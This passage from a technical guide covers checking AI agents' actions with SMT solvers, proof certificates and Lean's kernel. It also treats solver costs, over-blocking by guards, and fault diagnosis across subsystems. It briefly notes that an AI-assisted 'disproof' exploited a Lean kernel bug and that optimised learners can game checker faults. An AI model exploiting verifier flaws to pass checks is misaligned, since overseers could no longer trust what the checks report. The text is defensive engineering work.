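Anyone can check Z3's wrong "sat" above with a calculator. A "sat" comes with a model, and substituting its values into the formula shows whether they satisfy it. Sun and colleagues settle disagreements between solvers this way. If one solver returns a model that satisfies the formula, the solver that returned "unsat" is wrong.

An "unsat" answer can't be checked by substituting values, because it means that no possible choice of values works. This matters because the shop pays the refund when the solver returns "unsat". Evaluating the rule directly would avoid the problem, but the shop can't do that when a value is missing, as in the return-fee case. It could run two solvers and pay only if both return "unsat", which catches errors that only one of them makes. A stronger check is to have the solver record its reasoning as a proof certificate, which a much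 simpler program can check line by line.

### A certificate for a small SAT problem

Suppose the shop has three rules about fraud checks and approvals:

- Every refund needs a fraud check or a manager's approval.
- Every approved refund needs a fraud check.
- Every refund with a fraud check needs an approval.

The shop wants to prove that every refund therefore has both. With C for "has a fraud check" and P for "approved", the rules and the negated claim are:

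1. C ∨ P
2. C ∨ ¬P
3. ¬C ∨ P
4. ¬C ∨ ¬P

The solver returns "unsat" and a certificate with two lines. The first line is the lemma C. The second is the empty clause, an "or" with nothing in it, which can never be true. The checker tests each line by assuming that it is false and following what the clauses force:

- For the lemma, it assumes that C is false. Clause 1 then forces P to be true, and clause 2 forces P to be false. This is a contradiction, so C must be true, and the checker adds it to the list.
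- For the empty clause, there is nothing more to assume. C is true, so clause 3 forces P to be true and clause 4 forces P to be false. The clauses therefore contradict each other, and the "unsat" is correct.

Suppose the shop never had the second rule, but a buggy solver returned "unsat" with the same certificate. The checker assumes that C is false, and clause 1 forces P to be true. No contradiction follows, so the checker rejects the lemma, and the bug leads to a refusal instead of a wrong pass. The rejection is correct because an approved refund without a fraud check satisfies the three remaining clauses.

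The checker never guesses or backtracks, so it can be a short program. The certificate lists the lemmas the solver learned while searching, often including many that the proof doesn't need. For hard problems, the list can be very long.

### Certificates for SMT solvers

An SMT certificate also has to justify the theory lemmas. For the lemma in the return-fee case, the certificate can specify that the checker should add the three bounds, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −6. Strings, arrays and sets each need their own rules.

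SMT certificates are less uniform than SAT ones. Schurr (2021) explains in *Alethe* that theory solvers differ greatly from one another, and that SMT solvers also simplify formulas with many theory-specific tricks. Most proof formats therefore worked with only one solver. The Alethe format, which grew out of the veriT solver's format, is an attempt at a shared one. VeriT handles linear arithmetic and quantifiers but not strings, so its format had to be extended for other theories.

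Checkers still can't fully verify every solver proof. *Lean-SMT* (2025) tested checkers on proofs from cvc5, and Ethos, a checker written in C++, verified 98% of them. Some of cvc5's proofs contain holes, which are steps without a detailed justification. Checkers verify the other steps but accept the holes unchecked. An organization that wants certificates should run its own queries in advance, count the holes in the proofs, and treat any result whose proof has a hole as unproven.

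Certificates also take time to write and check. In the Lean-SMT tests, printing cvc5's proofs and passing them to Ethos took long enough that fewer proofs were produced. Lean-SMT receives the proofs directly and rebuilds them inside Lean, and on most problems its checking time was within a factor of ten of Ethos's. Certificates can also guard against rounding errors in network verifiers. *PICID* (2025) writes Alethe proofs for queries about neural networks, and the Carcara checker verifies them with exact arithmetic. Nobody has proved Carcara correct, but it is much smaller than the verifier whose proofs it checks.

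A certificate can be a valid proof for the wrong problem. SMT-LIB has two commands, `push` and `pop`, for adding assertions temporarily and then removing them. A checker might use them to test several refunds in the same session. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that Sundance, a new SMT solver that produces proofs, ignored these commands and combined every assertion in the file into a single problem. If a file contained a 60-dollar refund and a 140-dollar refund, the solver would receive both `amount = 60` and `amount = 140`. It would correctly return "unsat" for the combined problem, with a valid proof, and the checker would pay the 140 dollars. The refund check would catch this error because it first tests the facts alone, which would also return "unsat".

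### The small kernel of a theorem prover

Lean and similar provers send every proof through one small program, the kernel. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes Lean's kernel as its smallest and most trusted part, which checks proofs written in a very simple language. As with the proofs for Tether's policy, it does not matter who or what wrote the proof.

The design works only if the whole proof reaches the kernel. Lean REPL is a program that AI provers use to send steps to Lean. *NanoProof* (2026) reports that an older version accepted some incorrect proofs because it did not have the kernel check certain steps. NanoProof now re-checks every finished proof directly in Lean.

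A bug in the kernel is more serious. It can allow a proof of "False", a statement that is never true, and in ordinary logic any statement can be proved from it. Someone with a proof of "False" could prove that a policy never leaks secret data, even if it does.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel. Lean 4's developers added features to the kernel, partly for speed, which introduced some bugs. Carneiro and de Moura (2021) discussed an early one, in which the kernel's fast code for remainders of large numbers did not match Lean's own definition of a remainder. De Moura, who created Z3 and later Lean, posted a fix the same day.

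In the summer of 2026, people working with AI systems found several more soundness bugs. On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it passed Lean's kernel because of a different bug. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, according to their account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove "False", which he had found with the company's internal models.

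Lean also has independent kernels, written by other people, that can check the same proofs. The table shows how one of them, nanoda, did on the last four bugs, according to Lean's July and August release notes.

| Fault in Lean's kernel | Repair released | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete check of nested data types | 28 July | Did not share the fault, but had another that could be exploited in the same proof |
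| Answers to equality tests depended on earlier tests | 21 August | Rejected the false proofs |
| Wrong test for whether a term is a proposition | 21 August | Accepted the false proof |
| Memory corruption after a counter overflowed | 21 August | Not affected |

A learner optimised to satisfy a checker may exploit the checker's faults instead of following the rule. Kumar's AI-assisted "disproof" passed because of such a fault.

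According to Lean's September release notes, Selsam's three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own ordinary code. Proofs written by a language model, such as those for Tether's policy, are best treated as untrusted. Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, comparator, for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Hulin's bug did not affect it, but the nested-type bug could get past it, so the kernels such a tool uses also have to be up to date.

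Much more than company policies now depends on these programs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean that no person could check. The article argues that having several kernels is reassuring because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good reason to run more than one, but the faulty proposition test shows that two kernels can share a bug.

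*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) notes that the current kernel has no certificate of soundness. It lists three ways to deal with this: rechecking each proof with an independent verifier, proving the kernel correct, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. Lean4Lean combines the first two. It is an independent kernel written in Lean itself, so its developers can prove things about it, but in 2024 they reported only partial progress on proving it correct.

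## What do these checks cost at scale?

Suppose the shop grows until its agents propose 100,000 actions a day. Each check takes 20 milliseconds of processor time, 0.1% of the checks run out of time without an answer, and the checker wrongly refuses 0.5% of all actions. In one day, that comes to:

- 100,000 × 0.02 seconds = 2,000 processor-seconds
- 100,000 × 0.1% = 100 undecided actions
- 100,000 × 0.5% = 500 wrongly refused actions

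The 2,000 seconds of checking take one processor core about 33 minutes. If an employee needs three minutes to sort out each of the other 600 cases, the shop needs 30 hours of staff time a day. Finding the incorrect refusals takes longer, because they look like the correct ones. If the checker also correctly refuses 2,000 actions, employees have to read 2,500 refusals, which takes 125 hours.

The chance of a false block also grows over a conversation. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of being falsely blocked, the chance of at least one false block in ten actions is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%.

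False blocks are often correlated, because a badly fitting rule blocks the same kind of request every time. In a banking test, the gate in *NOMOS* allowed payments only to payees whom the user had named or who appeared in the transaction history. It therefore blocked payment of a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and asking again would not have helped. The agent completed 70.8% of harmless banking tasks with the gate and 79.2% without it, though there were only 16 tasks and the difference could be due to chance.

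### What each theory can cost

20 milliseconds is realistic only if the rules use only theories that solvers handle well. The table gives the worst case for each theory.

| Theory | Worst case | What it means for a rule writer |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | NP-complete | Use yes/no conditions freely in rules of ordinary size |
| Linear arithmetic, real numbers | Polynomial time for a plain list of constraints, NP-complete with "or" | Limits, sums and fixed percentages are usually cheap |
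| Linear arithmetic, whole numbers | NP-complete, even without "or" | Amounts in whole cents are usually cheap too |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, real numbers | Decidable, but the standard complete method can take doubly exponential time | Multiply as few unknowns together as possible |
| Nonlinear arithmetic, whole numbers | Undecidable | Look up one of the two factors before running the solver |
| Quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") | Undecidable in general | Quantify over a finite list, such as the trace |

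Polynomial time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of unknowns, and reaches about 4 billion with only five unknowns.

These limits apply only to values still unknown when the solver runs. If a refund equals a quantity times a unit price and both are unknown, the query is nonlinear. If the checker first looks up the quantity and finds that the customer bought three items, the refund is 3 × price, which is linear. If it also looks up the price, it can calculate the refund directly, without a solver.

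A team can also choose a rule language that leaves out the hard cases. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* uses a policy language derived from Datalog, which draws conclusions from facts by "if … then" rules. These rules can follow data through any number of intermediate steps. Evaluation in plain Datalog always ends because the rules can only combine existing values, not create new ones.

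### Solver time and model time

In most published systems, language-model calls take far longer than logic checks. The gate in *NOMOS* checks fixed rules in microseconds. *NOMOS* compares it with a reimplementation of a rival design, in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before each change to the records. That design added only 347 model calls across 250 simulated airline conversations, but the conversations took 74% longer on average.

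Winston and colleagues' checker adds both kinds of overhead. It uses a language model to fill in the values and allows up to three revisions, so a request whose plans keep failing the check can lead to four extractions and three new plans from the agent. Winston and colleagues measured how this affects compliance and task success, but not how long it takes.

Kamath and colleagues timed whole tasks with Agent-C, which runs Z3 on every complete tool call. With the model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard. They took 409 seconds with AgentSpec, another monitor, and 494 with DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge. Agent-C's extra 147 seconds include both solver time and the time the model spent rewriting text after a refusal. A guarded agent may also need more steps because it can't skip the required ones.

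Agent-C uses more tokens with closed models because it has to resend the whole prompt after each refusal. In the comparison on Qwen3-8B described earlier, resending raised the average input per agent call on airline tasks from 3,885 tokens to 6,522, and the average output from 415 to 899.

Soteria makes the agent write a verified plan first, which takes many more tokens. He et al. report the average price of model calls per task. The table also lists the price per success, which is that price divided by the share of tasks completed without a violation.

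| Tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 | Per task, no guard | Per task, Soteria | Per success, no guard | Per success, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.318 | $0.796 | $0.6 | $0.9 |
| Retail | $0.370 | $0.640 | $0.8 | $0.7 |
| Files and terminals | $0.972 | $0.431 | $8.4 | $2.3 |

On the airline tasks, Soteria costs two and a half times as much per task as running without it, a difference of $4,780 a day at 10,000 tasks a day. Customer conversations are expensive because the agent writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The file and terminal tasks need only one plan, and a good plan avoids wasted steps. On the retail tasks, a success cost slightly less with Soteria than without it, so whether the extra money is well spent depends on what a failed task costs the company.

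Most of the added cost comes from writing plans rather than checking them. With GPT-5.4-mini, an airline task cost 3.1 cents without a guard and 10.2 cents with an unverified plan. Verification raised the cost to 15.0 cents, because the agent had to rewrite plans that failed. The full system, with ready-made sub-plans and the runtime monitor, cost 12.5 cents.

The delay follows a similar pattern. The table shows how many seconds the planner and the executor, which carries out the plan, took per customer turn on the airline tasks. One turn in a hundred took longer than the 99th percentile.

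| Model | Planner, median | Planner, 99th percentile | Executor, median | Executor, 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 | 7.95 | 0.93 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 4.67 | 0.87 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.83 | 7.02 | 0.62 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 | 7.84 | 1.56 | 2.34 |

He and colleagues do not report how the planner's time splits between the language model and the verifier. They tested the runtime monitor separately, and the median step took about 1 second with it and 2.5 seconds without it. They attribute this to the monitor's early refusals, which save the agent from mistakes that take several model calls to repair.

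### Getting more out of each solver run

*A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022), by Neha Rungta of Amazon Web Services, describes a far larger load in analyzing access policies. At 20 milliseconds each, a billion queries a day would occupy about 230 processor cores around the clock, so avoiding repeated work is worthwhile. A timeout rate of 0.1% would leave a million queries undecided every day.

With incremental solving, the solver loads the rules once, and the checker adds and removes only the facts of each call. The solver can keep lemmas that follow from the rules alone for the next call, but it must discard those that depend on removed facts. Agent-C uses this method because each of its queries repeats the whole trace and adds one new event.

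A cache stores answers so that the solver doesn't have to find them again. This works well when the solver analyzes the same policy repeatedly, but less well for refunds, which differ in amount and order number. The cache must store each answer with every value it depended on and the version of the rules. If the shop left the approval out of those values, the checker could apply the answer for an approved 140-dollar refund to an unapproved one.

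A portfolio runs several solvers on the same query and takes the first definite answer. This helps when different solvers are slow on different queries. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) includes a set of difficult queries from a program-testing tool on which Z3 finished 99% of the runs within 20 minutes and cvc5 only 12%. The queries were chosen because they had timed out, apparently mostly in cvc5, so the set exaggerates the usual gap. Taking the first answer also means trusting whichever solver is fastest. Requiring two solvers to agree avoids this, but each check then takes as long as the slower solver, and more queries are left undecided.

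The biggest saving comes from compiling the rules to plain code. The refund rule becomes one line:

```
allow = (amount <= 100 or approved) and method in ("original", "gift card")
```

Several of the systems described earlier do this before deployment, including *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* and *interwhen*, which also stores a list of which function to run before each tool call. The solver then handles only calls with a missing value. If 2% of the shop's 100,000 actions have a missing value, the solver needs 40 seconds a day instead of 2,000, and the number of undecided actions falls from 100 to 2.

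### When a harmless edit causes a timeout

Rewording a query without changing its meaning can drastically change a solver's running time, an effect researchers call instability. Renaming `approved` to `manager_ok` or swapping two lines can change which value the solver guesses first. An unlucky first guess may leave the solver with millions of combinations to rule out, when a different guess might have led to an answer at once.

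Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues built a tool called Mariposa in 2023 to measure the stability of solver queries. As Evans and colleagues describe the method, the tool generates equivalent versions of a query, runs the solver on them, and records the share solved within the time limit. The query is stable if the solver handles nearly all of the versions, unsolvable if it handles almost none, and unstable if the share is in between.

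*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied Mariposa to programs written for Verus, a verifier for the Rust programming language. In their original versions, none of the 363 queries from the IronKV project and only 5 of the 1,472 from Splinter were unstable. Giving the solver more background facts made the proofs slightly less stable in most projects, but more stable in one.

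Evans and colleagues tested Z3 and cvc5 on about 60,000 variants of queries, changing only the order of the assertions. The queries came from bounded model checking, which looks for errors in program runs up to a fixed length; symbolic execution, which follows a program's paths with unknown inputs; and a solver competition. If a solver finished every variant of a query, they called the query unstable when the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the mean. If some variants timed out, they used a test like Mariposa's instead. "Hard" queries are those on which at least one of the two solvers had timed out.

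| Unstable queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Solver competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

On hard model-checking queries, cvc5 finished only 9% of the runs. Its 9% figure there doesn't show that it is reliable, because a query that almost always times out counts as unsolvable rather than unstable. In some cases, the original ordering took nearly 16 minutes and another took almost no time.

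None of these queries were about an agent's actions. Evans and colleagues found that slower queries tend to be less stable, so a refund check that takes a few milliseconds is probably stable. But they used a 20-minute time limit, and a query that always finishes within 20 minutes can still exceed a one-second limit half the time.

A team can measure its timeout rate before deployment by shuffling its own queries and running them under the real time limit. About 3,000 runs without a timeout would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. The team can also give the solver only the rules that concern the tool being called, or first rewrite every query into a standard form so that the solver receives the same input for equivalent versions. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) takes the second approach. Finding a perfect standard form is itself a hard problem,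 but Evans and colleagues report that the method works well in most cases.

### What to do with "unknown"

The time limit determines how much computation the undecided cases use. Agent-C gives Z3 two minutes per query. With that limit, the shop's 100 timeouts would use 12,000 processor-seconds, six times as much as all the other checks together, and each affected customer would wait two minutes without getting a result. A one-second limit would cut the 12,000 processor-seconds to 100, but some slower queries that would have succeeded would also time out.

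After a timeout, the checker can block the action, allow it, or pass it to a person. Suppose 2 of the 100 undecided actions break a rule and each review takes three minutes.

| Response | Breaches carried out | Permissible actions refused | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0 | 98 | None, until customers complain |
| Allow | 2 | 0 | None, until someone finds the breach |
| Escalate | 0, if reviewers make no mistakes | 0, but all 98 wait | 5 hours |

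If p is the probability of a breach, L the loss it causes, B the cost of refusing a permissible action and R the cost of a review, the expected cost of each undecided action is:

- Block: (1 − p) × B
- Allow: p × L
- Escalate: R

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being harmful (p). If allowing a harmful action loses $140 (L), blocking a harmless one loses $5 (B), and a review costs $2 (R), the expected cost per action is $4.90 for blocking, $2.80 for allowing and $2.00 for escalating to review. If reviews cost $3, allowing would be cheapest.

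That calculation is dangerous for payments because it estimates p from ordinary customers. If the shop allows undecided refunds, an attacker can try to cause timeouts, for instance with an order of thousands of items. For those refunds, p would be close to 1. Allowing undecided actions is reasonable only when they do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as looking up an opening time. Agent-C treats a timeout as a refusal.

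An attacker who can cause timeouts can also flood the reviewers with escalated cases, so the shop should cap the review queue and block whatever exceeds the cap.

Sometimes the checker can avoid the choice. If the solver times out because the order total is missing, the checker can wait for the database to return it and then evaluate the rule directly. In Soteria, when the verifier can't prove a plan within the allowed attempts, the agent continues with the best partly verified plan and a warning about the unproved rules. This is acceptable because the runtime monitor still tests every call.

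### Writing the rules and keeping them current

He and colleagues needed a few hours to produce the formulas for each of their three domains, which have 24, 33 and 41. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the team spent most of the time reading the policy and checking the drafts. They went through each policy clause by clause to make sure that every enforceable rule about changing records had at least one formula. If "a few hours" means four, each formula took six to ten minutes on average.

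That is quick, but the policies were short benchmark documents and the people were specialists. At the same rate, the 1,467 rules that the AWS tool extracted from a 274-page document would take 147 to 245 hours to review. The review could take longer, because reviewers also have to consider how rules interact.

Sankar and colleagues' three customer-service policies have 45 rules for 43 tools and take up 583 lines of Lean. When Sankar and colleagues tested their method on applications from seven other domains, they reused a single policy template but still had to supply a reviewed description of what each of 199 tools does. When there are many tools, describing them can be more work than writing the rules.

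How much of this a language model can take over depends on the system. Winston and colleagues tried four methods of turning the airline policy into SMT-LIB:

1. A model that wrote the rules directly made syntax errors and left rules incomplete.
2. A model that received Z3's error messages produced 50 to 60 valid lines but omitted many essential rules.
3. AWS's automated reasoning tool produced about 600 lines. A language model judged that these covered 95% of the policy, but many rules were too loose.
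4. The version they used came from the same tool with special instructions, followed by manual corrections. They found some of the faults only by running the benchmark.

Kamath and colleagues got better results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote rules in Agent-C's own language, and on the retail tasks these matched the handwritten rules in compliance and task success. The language has built-in terms such as "before" and "after", which probably makes it easier to write than SMT-LIB. However, the comparison used only one agent model and one set of tasks.

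The checks also need maintenance after deployment. Suppose the shop raises its refund limit from 100 to 150 dollars. Changing the formula takes seconds, but the limit also appears in the agent's instructions, the compiled code, the test cases and perhaps stored answers. If someone updates the instructions but not the checker, the agent will offer refunds of 120 dollars and the checker will block them. If 1% of the 100,000 daily actions are refunds between 100 and 150 dollars, this causes up to 1,000 false blocks a day, twice as many as all other causes combined.

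Tools change too, often without notice to the people who maintain the rules. If a new version of the refund tool expects cents instead of dollars, the rule `amount <= 100` blocks every unapproved refund above one dollar, which is obvious within minutes. A change from cents to dollars is worse, because the rule `amount <= 10000` would then allow unapproved refunds of up to $10,000 instead of $100.

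Automatic checks catch some of these faults. The gate in *NOMOS* retests its rules each time it loads them and removes any that can never be satisfied. Soteria compares each tool's result with its formal description and stops the task if they disagree, because any proof about the plan relied on that description. Neither check would necessarily catch the change from cents to dollars, because the rule can still be satisfied and the tool may still return a normal confirmation. To catch it, the shop can keep a short list of refunds with known verdicts, including one just above the limit, and run them through a test copy of the whole system after every change to the rules, the tools or the solver. Running the list under the real time limit also shows whether a change has made a query slow.

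## What can a consistency check between subsystems detect?

The refund rule can be right and the solver sound while the systems behind the agent contradict one another. Take the purchase that the order database lists at 80 dollars and the agent's summary at 180, and suppose the payment provider's record also shows 80. The consistency checker writes each output as a statement, adds the constraints that link them, and runs a solver on the whole set:

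- database = 80
- payment = 80
- summary = 180
- database = payment ∧ payment = summary

The solver returns "unsat", so at least one of the four lines is false. The false line may be the constraint. If a customer pays part of an order with a gift card, the card payment is legitimately lower than the order total, and the checker raises a false alarm.

### From a conflict to a diagnosis

When the solver returns "unsat", it can also return a core, which is a set of statements that conflict. Here the core might contain the database figure, the summary figure and the constraint. These cannot all be true, but the core does not identify which one is false. The payment figure, the summary figure and the constraint form a second core, which the solver may not report because one core is enough to justify its answer.

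*A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) shows how to use conflicts to identify which components may have failed. Each component's statement is assumed to hold only if the component is working. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction if all the others work. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Each diagnosis includes at least one member of every conflict set, and removing any component from it would leave some conflict set with no member in the diagnosis.

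If the constraint is right, the shop has two minimal conflict sets:

{database, summary} and {payment, summary}

One diagnosis is {summary}, which hits both. The other is {database, payment}. Logic alone cannot choose between them.

Reiter's main example is a circuit of five gates that adds three bits. For the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1, but the faulty circuit outputs 1 and 0. One gate feeds both outputs, so its failure alone would explain both wrong outputs. In each of the two other diagnoses, a pair of gates has failed. An engineer can narrow down the diagnoses by measuring a wire inside the circuit.

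A program that has to choose a diagnosis without another measurement usually picks the one with the fewest faults. In the shop example, that is {summary}, meaning that only the summary is wrong. But if a faulty import wrote the same wrong price into the database and the payment system, the program marks the summary's price as false even though it is the only correct one.

Reiter also showed that a diagnosis exists only if the system description and the observations are consistent. If the contradiction remains even when every component is allowed to be faulty, the mistake is in the constraints or the observations. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published algorithm could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version with a proof.

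### Why contradictory facts prove everything

A contradiction between subsystems is dangerous if it reaches the refund check. Suppose one system records a refund as approved and another records it as not approved, and the checker accepts both as facts. Classical logic then allows this argument:

1. The refund is approved.
2. Therefore, the refund is approved or the customer may have 10,000 dollars. An "or" needs only one true part.
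3. The refund is not approved.
4. Therefore, the customer may have 10,000 dollars.

The same derivation would prove any claim, not just the one about the 10,000 dollars. Some non-classical logics don't allow the last step, but SMT solvers use classical logic. The refund check therefore tests whether the facts are consistent on their own before it adds the negated rule.

When that first test fails, the shop can still take any action on the order that is permitted under every diagnosis. If the order total is either 80 or 180 dollars, a partial refund of 60 dollars is within the limit and below the total in both cases. A full refund has to wait, because at 180 dollars it would need approval. This method assumes that one of the diagnoses is right. If all three figures are wrong and the order cost 50 dollars, a 60-dollar refund is too much.

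### When every pair agrees

Engineers often compare subsystems two at a time, because each team knows its neighbours' data best. This can miss a contradiction that involves three of them. Let x, y and z be the times of payment, shipping and refund for one order, and suppose three logs report:

- A: x < y
- B: y < z
- C: z < x

Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three imply that the payment happened before itself. Pairwise checks would therefore all pass. A solver that receives all three statements finds the contradiction easily, because it is the kind of loop that the arithmetic solver checks for in the return-fee case.

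Database researchers have determined when pairwise checks are enough. Each subsystem's output can be treated as a table that lists the combinations of values it allows. Two tables are consistent if they allow exactly the same combinations of values in the columns they share. A set of tables is globally consistent if every table in it can be produced by dropping columns from the same larger table. In *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes*, Beeri, Fagin and colleagues (1983) proved, as Atserias and Kolaitis restate it, that pairwise consistency guarantees global consistency exactly when the arrangement of columns is acyclic.

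A simple procedure tests for this, and Duke CS's *Lecture 22 Advanced Joins* (2016) lists it among the equivalent conditions. It repeats two steps for as long as either applies:

- Delete any column that appears in only one table.
- Delete any table whose columns all appear in another table.

If nothing is left, the arrangement is acyclic. For example, tables with columns (x, y) and (y, z) are both removed. With a third table (z, x), every column appears in two tables and no table's columns are all contained in another table, so neither step applies and the arrangement is cyclic.

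The theorem's pairwise condition is stricter than "both could be true". Suppose the warehouse reports that a parcel left on Monday or Tuesday. The courier has scans of two parcels that might be this one. One left on Monday and arrived on Wednesday, and the other left on Thursday and arrived on Saturday. The customer reports that the parcel arrived on Saturday. Any two of these reports can be true together, but all three cannot, even though the arrangement is acyclic. The theorem does not apply yet because the two reports of the departure day allow different days, Monday or Tuesday for the warehouse and Monday or Thursday for the courier.

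A program can check the tables by deleting every row that has no match in the neighbouring table. The scan that arrived on Wednesday doesn't match the customer's "Saturday", so the program deletes it. The remaining scan left on Thursday, which matches neither the warehouse's Monday nor its Tuesday, so the program deletes both. If a table ends up empty, the tables contradict each other. In an acyclic arrangement, passing deletions along the chain in both directions always determines whether the tables are consistent. A cyclic arrangement may need a solver to search all the tables at once.

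### How many faults can mutual tests identify?

The shop had two figures of 80 and one of 180, so it seems natural to take the 180 as the false one. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) worked out when such reasoning is safe. In their model, the units of a computer system test one another. A working unit's test gives the right result, while a faulty unit's test may pass or fail regardless of the truth. They proved that if at most t units are faulty, the test results can always identify all the faulty ones only if the system has at least 2t + 1 units.

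The proof for t = 2 splits four units into two pairs. Suppose every test within a pair passes and every test between the pairs fails. These results are possible if the first pair is faulty, because a faulty unit's tests can give any result. They are also possible if the second pair is faulty, so no method can tell from the results which pair is faulty.

If five units all test one another and at most two are faulty, the faulty units can be identified from the results. At least three units are working, and they all pass one another's tests. Units that all pass one another's tests are either all working or all faulty. Three such units must therefore be working, since at most two can be faulty, and their tests of the other two are reliable.

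Besides having enough units, the system needs at least t others to test each unit, since otherwise all its testers could be faulty at once. Preparata and colleagues illustrate this with five units in a ring, where each tests only the next. Suppose unit 5's test of unit 1 fails and all the other tests pass. If at most two units are faulty, unit 1 must be one of them, but unit 2 may be faulty as well, because only unit 1 tests it. An engineer can still replace unit 1 and run the tests again.

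Comparing two units can detect a disagreement but cannot identify the faulty unit. That is enough if there is a safe response whichever unit is faulty. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway system near Gothenburg where two programs control the signals, which turn red if the programs' results differ.

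The limit t is an assumption. With three figures for the order total, the shop can identify one false figure if no more than one is false, but it cannot establish from the figures alone that this condition holds.

### Obstacle detection in a self-driving car

*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies this theory to the software that estimates a self-driving car's position. Some of the software's modules estimate the same quantity from different sensors. For example, one module estimates the car's motion from camera images and another from laser scans, so a monitor can compare the two estimates.

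Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, then built monitors for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and tested them in a simulator. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and a fourth module fuses the results. The monitors compare each of the six pairs of outputs in three ways:

- Do both outputs contain the same number of obstacles in the area that both cover?
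- Are matched obstacles less than 2.5 metres apart?
- Do matched obstacles have the same class, such as car or bicycle?

One of the monitors then searches for the smallest set of faults that explains all 18 results, much as in Reiter's theory. Other monitors use probabilities or a neural network trained on examples of faults. Antonante and colleagues report that some of their monitors identified faults more accurately than common alternatives and detected failures early enough to stop the car in realistic scenarios. They typically ran in under five milliseconds.

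If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a non-existent obstacle elsewhere, the number of obstacles is still right, so the count test passes. The position test would probably fail, because it would match the pedestrian with the false obstacle, but the monitor might then report the wrong kind of fault. There are only four outputs to compare for each kind of failure, so under the 2t + 1 bound the monitor can identify at most one faulty output with certainty. The fused output also depends on the other outputs, so if the fusion module copies a mistake from the camera, the fused and camera outputs agree.

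Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two image classifiers cannot reveal a failure if both learned from similar data and give the same wrong label.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose three components each answer a yes/no question and are each wrong 5% of the time. The system takes the majority answer and raises an alarm whenever the three disagree. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two components are:

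3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

Now suppose that a tenth of each component's errors have a common cause that makes all three wrong at once. This happens in 0.5% of cases. In the remaining 99.5%, each component has to be wrong independently about 4.52% of the time for its total to stay at 5%:

0.5% + 99.5% × (3 × 0.0452² × 0.9548 + 0.0452³) = 1.09%

| | Independent errors | A tenth of errors shared |
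|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 0.73% | 1.09% |
| All three wrong, no alarm | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| Components disagree, alarm | 14.3% | 12.9% |

The majority is wrong only one and a half times as often, but errors that raise no alarm become about 40 times as common. At 100,000 decisions a day, they rise from about a dozen to about 500. Alarms also become slightly rarer, so someone who watches only the alarm rate would conclude that the system had improved.

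### Do separately built components fail independently?

In N-version programming, different people write the same program and the versions vote on the output. Engineers have long hoped that this would make the versions' errors independent. Knight and Leveson tested this by giving one specification to students at two universities, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the task. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

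Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures at the measured rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Several programs tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are on a line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

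Knight and Leveson tested only one application. They concluded that voting may improve reliability less than the theory of independent errors predicts, but they did not claim that it is useless. Supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

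Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that subsystems fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low, as they are for the most critical systems. Shared failures would be too rare for anyone to run enough tests to count them.

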